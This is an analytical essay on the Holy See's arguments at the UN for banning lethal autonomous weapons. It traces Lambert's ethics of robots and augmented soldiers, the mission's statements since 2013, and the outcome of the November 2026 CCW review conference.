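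The claim that machines follow rules is also ambiguous. A neural network follows instructions for doing arithmetic, but none of them need be a rule such as "shoot anyone with a gun" that it could break. Its weakness is that nobody may be able to explain why it fired.

The Vatican is more careful than Lambert here. *Antiqua et Nova* accepts that AI can produce solutions its programmers did not foresee, and says only that AI cannot "currently" replicate moral discernment. It also holds that a future AI that seemed truly intelligent would remain merely functional, so it too does not treat performance as proof of thought.

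### Encounter, and death by robot

Lambert's remaining argument is that a force of robots would remove occasions for compassion and forgiveness between enemies, such as the fraternisation between opposing troops in the First World War. In Lambert's view, lasting peace requires people to see former enemies as brothers and sisters, and for this they need to meet. The French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas held that another person's face interrupts our self-absorption and makes us responsible for that person. Paul Ricœur, another French philosopher, described forgiveness as a gift that goes beyond what justice can demand, and Lambert infers that no algorithm can produce it.

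But the crews of high-altitude bombers and missile batteries don't see their victims' faces either. Lambert accepts the comparison but argues that autonomous weapons make an existing evil worse, because they cut the link between the attacker and the weapon as well as increasing the distance from the victim. A bomber crew still has some control because it can turn back.

This is a reasonable objection to handing a whole war over to machines, but it is weaker against a single robot working alongside soldiers, who can still take prisoners and help the wounded. It also does not fit Lambert's classification of robots. A remotely piloted ground vehicle is as faceless as an autonomous one, yet his ban would not cover it. And meeting the enemy can provoke cruelty, which is why Arkin wants robots.

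Lambert locates the wrong in how the attackers treat their own action. They want someone dead without being personally engaged in the killing, and he finds this hypocritical. He explicitly declines to argue that being killed by a robot is a special indignity, writing that napalm dropped by a human pilot shows no more respect for human dignity.

Other writers do argue from the victim's dignity, and Lambert cites a group of essays on the question in a 2016 collection on autonomous weapons. The best-known advocate is Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, who argued that death by algorithm treats people as mere targets because no human has considered whether this particular person should die.

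Lambert's position avoids an awkward ranking of terrible deaths, but he does not hold it consistently. In the same essay, he also calls it inhuman that a machine reduces a person to a set of numbers. This objection is about how the weapon treats its victim, and it is very close to Heyns's.

### Augmented soldiers

Lambert applies the same principle to augmented soldiers. He welcomes devices that help people carry heavy loads, exoskeletons that let disabled people walk, and prostheses. He rejects any augmentation that turns a soldier into an object or a slave.

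Transhumanists object that nobody can separate augmentation from repair, because an artificial part may work better than the natural one it replaces. Lambert agrees that some repairs also augment, but he thinks the distinction holds if people judge each change by whether it is compatible with human nature, which he regards as fixed and objective. On this view, restoring a lost function is legitimate even if the restored function is stronger than before.

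Lambert also wants every augmentation to be reversible. One of his reasons is religious in tone, since he regards the body as a gift. For readers who reject that idea, he adds that soldiers grow older, leave the army, and may no longer want what it put into them. Reversibility is a sensible precaution but a poor absolute rule, because vaccinations are irreversible and few people think they degrade soldiers. Lambert would presumably allow vaccines because they protect health, but then a treatment's purpose matters more than its reversibility.

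Lambert also argues that soldiers should have the right to refuse augmentation on grounds of health or conscience. He tolerates a pilot taking a drug once if the safety of the people on board depends on it, but he does not let military needs override a soldier's long-term health. He says little about how freely soldiers can refuse in an army, where a soldier who does so may lose a posting or the unit's trust.

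Lambert's strongest case is the "cyber puppet", a soldier whose body contains tiny robots that others control. On command, they could release stimulants into a whole regiment, or poison into a captured commando who is about to reveal secrets. Soldiers under such control could not properly judge or refuse an order, so they could not fully answer for what they did. This links Lambert's work on augmented soldiers to his work on robots, since both the controlled soldier and the robot lack freedom. But tracing responsibility is harder with these soldiers than with robots. He notes that recording everything soldiers do would help to identify crimes but would also invade their privacy.

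Lambert also suggests that human weakness can be useful because tired soldiers eventually have to stop fighting. Drugs that prevent sleep could make battles longer and more violent. He does not consider that exhausted soldiers also make mistakes, some of which kill civilians.

Much of this works without agreement about human nature. People of most outlooks can accept that soldiers should keep their health and control their own actions, and armies need soldiers to have that control if they are to punish crimes. The principle of consistency adds little by itself, because its results depend on how a person is defined. A transhumanist who defines people by their capacity to remake themselves could adopt the principle and approve almost any augmentation. Lambert's own phrasing of it, "what we define to be a human person", fits poorly with his belief in a fixed nature.

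The disagreement is unavoidable when a volunteer understands the risks and wants a permanent genetic change that improves endurance. Such a soldier stays free and responsible, and may stay healthy. Lambert can object only by arguing that the body has an integrity that people should not alter for military purposes. *Antiqua et Nova* supports his argument by grounding human dignity in the unity of body and soul, but that is unlikely to persuade a government that does not already share the belief.

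## How the mission has used these ideas at the UN

Tomasi made several of these arguments at the UN four years before the foundation published Lambert's essays, so the mission's ethical case predates the working paper. Lambert may still have influenced that case before the paper appeared.

### From 2013 to 2016

In November 2013 Tomasi addressed the CCW meeting that adopted the first mandate on LAWS, speaking mostly about drones. In *Holy See Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Drones*, Tomasi (2013) argued that an automated system relies on its programming and has no innate capacity to tell right from wrong. He added that automation makes it harder to know who is accountable when an attack goes wrong, and doubted that a human in the loop is enough if the operator lacks both training and time to think.

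Tomasi's speech of May 2014 contains most of the phrases the mission still uses. He demanded "meaningful" human intervention in decisions over life and death, warned of an "accountability vacuum", and called moral reasoning "more than simply a collection of algorithms". He didn't need Lambert for any of this, because the British organisation Article 36 had popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" the year before, and the "ethical governor" he dismissed was Arkin's name for his software.

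The mission's language became much more philosophical in April 2015. In an address that Vatican Radio published in full, Tomasi said that people must judge any transfer of power to machines by its "anthropological coherence". He cited Levinas on the face of the other person, took his account of prudence from Aristotle and Aquinas, and mentioned augmented soldiers. The mission's longer paper, which it distributed, defines a robot by its sensors, its processors and its means of acting, and discusses robots that trade on financial markets. All of this recurs in Lambert's essays two years later, sometimes in nearly the same words.

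Lambert probably advised the mission in 2015 or drafted text for it, but there is no public proof. "Coherence" and "consistency" are both natural translations of the French *cohérence*, and the 2015 paper has other traces of a French original, such as "juste milieu" and "deresponsabilization". Lambert's article *Les robots, les hommes et la paix*, also from 2015, sets out the same principle. That October, Catholic military chaplains held an international course on humanitarian law, and the Vatican's publishing house later printed a talk from it, *L'utilisation des armes létales autonomes et des drones* (2017). The University of Namur lists the talk among its research, so the speaker was probably Lambert. But the mission's paper carries only the mission's name, and a French-speaking diplomat who knew Lambert's work could have written it.

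The foundation may have brought the two together, since finding experts for the mission is one of its jobs, but this is also a guess. In 2017 the working paper clearly added the classification of robots, the distinction between strong and weak supervision, the argument against legal personality for robots, a full essay on augmented soldiers and a checklist.

De La Rochefoucauld introduces the mission's texts in the book as "selected documents", but the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots describes them on its web page for the book as all of the Holy See's statements. The selection omits the 2013 speech, which is the best evidence that the mission started without Lambert.

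### The practical arguments

The mission also gives states reasons that do not depend on a view of the human person. In 2014 Tomasi argued that only large states were likely to develop complex autonomous weapons, but that others would copy them without much difficulty. He said the inventor's advantage has been temporary, from the crossbow to the drone. The 2015 paper adds that terrorists could arm cheap civilian robots. A treaty would do little to prevent this, because armed groups do not sign treaties and nobody can ban the parts of a hobby drone. It could still stop large armies and their suppliers from producing the advanced systems that others would copy, so this argument for a treaty is stronger for expensive weapons than for cheap ones.

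In 2016 the mission argued that an arms race would force every country to keep spending, because computing advances too fast for any country to keep a lead for long. The editorial in de La Rochefoucauld and Saldi's volume contains a related prediction of a race that would be faster and harder to control than the nuclear one and would take money from health and education.

Military planners can draw the opposite conclusion from the same facts. CREC's *Armes autonomes et combats a haute intensite* (2022), a note from the research centre of the Saint-Cyr military schools, describes swarms that overwhelm a country's defences and attacks too fast for people to handle, even with computers advising them. A country that gave up autonomous defences while its rivals kept theirs would be exposed. This is a good reason for a mutual ban, but states would need a way to check that rivals were complying.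 That could be difficult because the difference between a supervised drone and an autonomous one may be a software setting. None of the mission's four reprinted texts explains how inspectors would tell them apart.

Tomasi also warned that autonomous weapons make war too easy. He accepted that governments may legitimately protect their own soldiers, but he thought a government would go to war more readily if it had no soldiers' deaths to explain. But this argument applies equally to cruise missiles and piloted drones. Tomasi first made it in 2013 about piloted drones, which fall outside the mission's definition of LAWS. The 2017 editorial argues that governments have a more selfish reason to worry, because an enemy who can't hurt a country's soldiers will target its civilians instead.

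The mission's evidence on civilian fear also comes mostly from weapons other than autonomous ones. In 2013 Tomasi spoke of large populations living in constant fear of drone strikes. The 2015 paper cites the siren of the German Stuka dive bomber and the sound of the V-1 flying bomb, and argues that robots permanently overhead, choosing targets at unexpected moments, could be even more stressful. But the Stuka had a pilot, and so did most of the drones people feared. The fear probably depends more on what is overhead and how often it strikes than on who or what picks the target. The mission is right that a weapon can satisfy the rules on distinction and proportionality and still traumatise a town, but that is a reason to restrict piloted drones as well.

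Tomasi cited the protocol on blinding lasers as a precedent. In 2016 Jurkovič added a list of weapons that states had regulated only after terrible suffering, among them chemical weapons, cluster munitions and landmines. However, autonomy differs from blinding lasers, which have one narrow purpose and which armies could give up with little loss. Engineers can add autonomy to many kinds of weapon, and armies value it highly. The laser precedent also depended on acting early. InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026) describes drones and systems with AI as now widespread in the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East. Landmines may be the better model today, because states banned them after decades of use and outside the CCW.

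In 2016 the mission argued that LAWS were useless against the most common wars of the time, which it identified as terrorism, urban warfare and asymmetrical conflict. That argument is weaker now. Two large armies have been fighting each other in Ukraine since 2022, and the argument gives neither a convincing reason to do without LAWS.

### The ten-point check list

Lambert's check list was the working paper's most direct offer to diplomats. In shortened form, its questions are:

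1. Are the robots predictable, and do they stay within the limits that the authorities set?
2. Do people remain free, or do the machines gradually enslave them?
3. Can an individual still object, and refuse to be augmented?
4. Does the technology serve people and fit their dignity?
5. Does it respect the body, and can soldiers reverse their augmentations?
6. Does it respect private life, and who could use the data?
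7. How does it affect civilians, including through fear and acts of revenge?
8. Does it leave room for compassion, forgiveness and other human relations?
9. Do its users understand the limits of algorithms?
10. Can we clearly identify who is responsible?

The first and last questions are the most practical. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to review whether new weapons are lawful, and a ministry could add both questions to that review. A weapon would then fail if its makers could not say where it might go, or if its commanders could not say who would be responsible for it.

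Most of the other questions are too open-ended to settle anything. Lambert sets no threshold for failing and does not say who should judge the answers. A government could truthfully reply that it knows the limits of algorithms and still deploy the weapon. The fourth question is no more neutral than the principle of anthropological consistency. The list also mixes robots with augmented soldiers, whom the CCW talks on LAWS do not cover.

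There is no sign that any government or the expert group has used the list. Its best chance was probably in 2017 and 2018, when the group was new and still looking for common terms.

### Other readers of the paper

The working paper's clearest audience was campaigners and church bodies such as the EU bishops' commission. The United States bishops have posted Tomasi's 2013 speech, which is not in the book, on their website. Their best-known intervention on a related subject is a 2015 letter to the White House about drone killings, which Catholic Review describes. The letter predates the paper, so it could not have drawn on it.

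Somebody probably also sent Lambert's *The Humanization of Robots*, the first of the three essays, to the European Commission or attached it to a file there. FragDenStaat, a German freedom-of-information platform, holds a separate copy whose file name includes what looks like a 2021 number from the Commission's document register. The number isn't evidence that any official read the essay.

### What the Holy See has asked for since 2017

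Any change the working paper made to the mission's language should appear in Jurkovič's statement of November 2018, but that statement mainly reused the mission's earlier speeches. Catholic News Agency's *Holy See renews appeal to ban killer robots* (2018) quotes him as saying that "now is the time to prevent LAWS from becoming the reality of tomorrow's warfare", a sentence he had already used in April 2016. He also repeated his request for a "courageous" decision to prohibit them, adding only the words "and enlightened". According to The Catholic Spirit's *Vatican official*, he recommended precaution and prevention, as Tomasi had in 2014.

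By December 2021 the Holy See was openly disappointed with the expert group and wanted a legally binding instrument (Zengarini, 2021, *Holy See urges international agreement on killer robots*). It gave that month's review conference a paper on turning ethical concerns into rules. It also proposed an international organisation for AI, which could in principle help with the problem of inspection.

Balestrero came closest to Lambert's language in March 2024, when he called machines "objects and not subjects", as Merlo reported. The 2017 editorial makes the same distinction, but it is common in Catholic and Kantian ethics. His statement that August is better evidence of his sources, because it has notes. Catholic News World's *Vatican's UN Observer, Archbishop Balestrero, Calls for a Ban on Lethal A.I* (2024) reproduces all five notes. Three refer to Pope Francis's speech on AI at the G7 summit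 two months earlier, one to the Holy See's 2021 paper and one to *Laudato Si'*. None refers to the foundation. By then the pope had spoken about these weapons himself, and a nuncio would naturally quote him before Lambert.

In 2024 the Holy See's separate mission in New York backed the UN Secretary-General's call for states to conclude, by 2026, a binding ban on LAWS that work without human control or oversight. On 22 May 2025 the Holy See (2025) said it "strongly supports" such an instrument and called human control a moral responsibility as well as a legal matter.

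| Date | Main request |
|---|---|
| 2013 | A mandate to discuss LAWS |
| 2014 | Meaningful human involvement, and action before the weapons spread |
| 2015 | A ban on lethal weapons that can escape effective human control |
| 2016 and 2018 | A ban on LAWS |
| 2021 | A legally binding instrument |
| 2024 and 2025 | A binding ban by 2026 (from the New York mission) |
| 2026 | A moratorium at once, then a treaty that bans some LAWS and regulates the rest |

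The Holy See made its most precise request so far in 2026, in a position paper for that November's review conference. It repeated its call for a moratorium on developing and using LAWS. Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems* reports that the Holy See also wants a specific prohibition on systems that attack people, and on any "whose use can be expected to cause accidental human casualties". InfoVaticana adds that a treaty would regulate all other systems.

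This position is much closer to the Red Cross's than to Lambert's. The mission now judges a weapon by whom it attacks and whom it may hit by accident, so a fixed program that targets people is as unacceptable as one that rewrites itself. The word "innovative", central to the mission's definition in 2015, seems to have disappeared, along with anthropological consistency and the grades of supervision. Dropping them was sensible, because diplomats can debate whether a weapon targets people without first finding out how its software learned.

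The new wording also has problems. A weapon that attacks only tanks might fall outside the ban, although tanks have crews. Taken literally, the phrase about accidental casualties is stricter than the law for any other weapon. The rule of proportionality allows some incidental deaths, and almost any weapon that explodes near a town can be expected to cause some. The Holy See may intend this stricter standard, but few armies would accept it.

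The Holy See still makes some of its older arguments, in different words. Catholic World Report's *Holy See to UN weapons conference* (2026) quotes it as saying that machines "can make only calculations" and that moral judgement also requires conscience and recognition of others as people. Tomasi said much the same in 2014. The paper also links lasting peace to the way armies fight, as the mission did in 2015, citing Levinas. A newer concern is that the algorithms of opposing sides could interact in unforeseen ways and escalate a conflict before anyone could stop it.

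The paper relies mainly on *Magnifica humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV's encyclical of May 2026. The Holy See took from it the demand for responsible human control and, according to InfoVaticana, the appeal to halt the technological arms race. Leo returned to the subject on 30 October. *Pope Leo says AI 'must be disarmed' ahead of weapons talks* (Silverman, 2026) quotes him as preferring a reliable system to a very powerful one "whose consequences cannot be adequately foreseen or controlled". Lambert gives a similar reason for banning innovative robots, though Leo was speaking about AI in general.

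The encyclical has also opened a dispute about just war theory. InfoVaticana reports that Cardinal Michael Czerny said in Sofia, in the week of the conference, that the pope considers the theory superseded. The position paper avoids the question and keeps to humanitarian law. This is useful in negotiations because states can agree on how they may fight without settling when war is justified. The mission has long been wary of the theory. Tomasi complained in 2015 that people had used it to defend immoral conflicts.

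### The review conference of November 2026

The expert group adopted its final report on 3 September 2026, and the review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. In a joint statement that Silverman quotes, the UN Secretary-General and the president of the Red Cross had called the conference the clearest path to treaty negotiations. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count of supporting states at the halfway point.

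That support was not enough under the consensus rule. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text changed. Russia held up the agenda on the first day. A clear majority then backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but by Thursday evening all its operative parts were in square brackets, which meant that states had not agreed on them. On Friday delegates discussed a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain.

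At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft still committed states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose content and legal force are still undecided. Løvold blames the United States as well as Russia, and writes that either country can now veto any later move to binding rules within the CCW.

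The Holy See's position paper is dated 19 November, the Thursday when the number of brackets in the text increased, so the paper probably had little chance to affect the text. States did not agree to the moratorium or the treaty that the Holy See asked for. They will also miss the 2026 deadline that its New York mission had supported.
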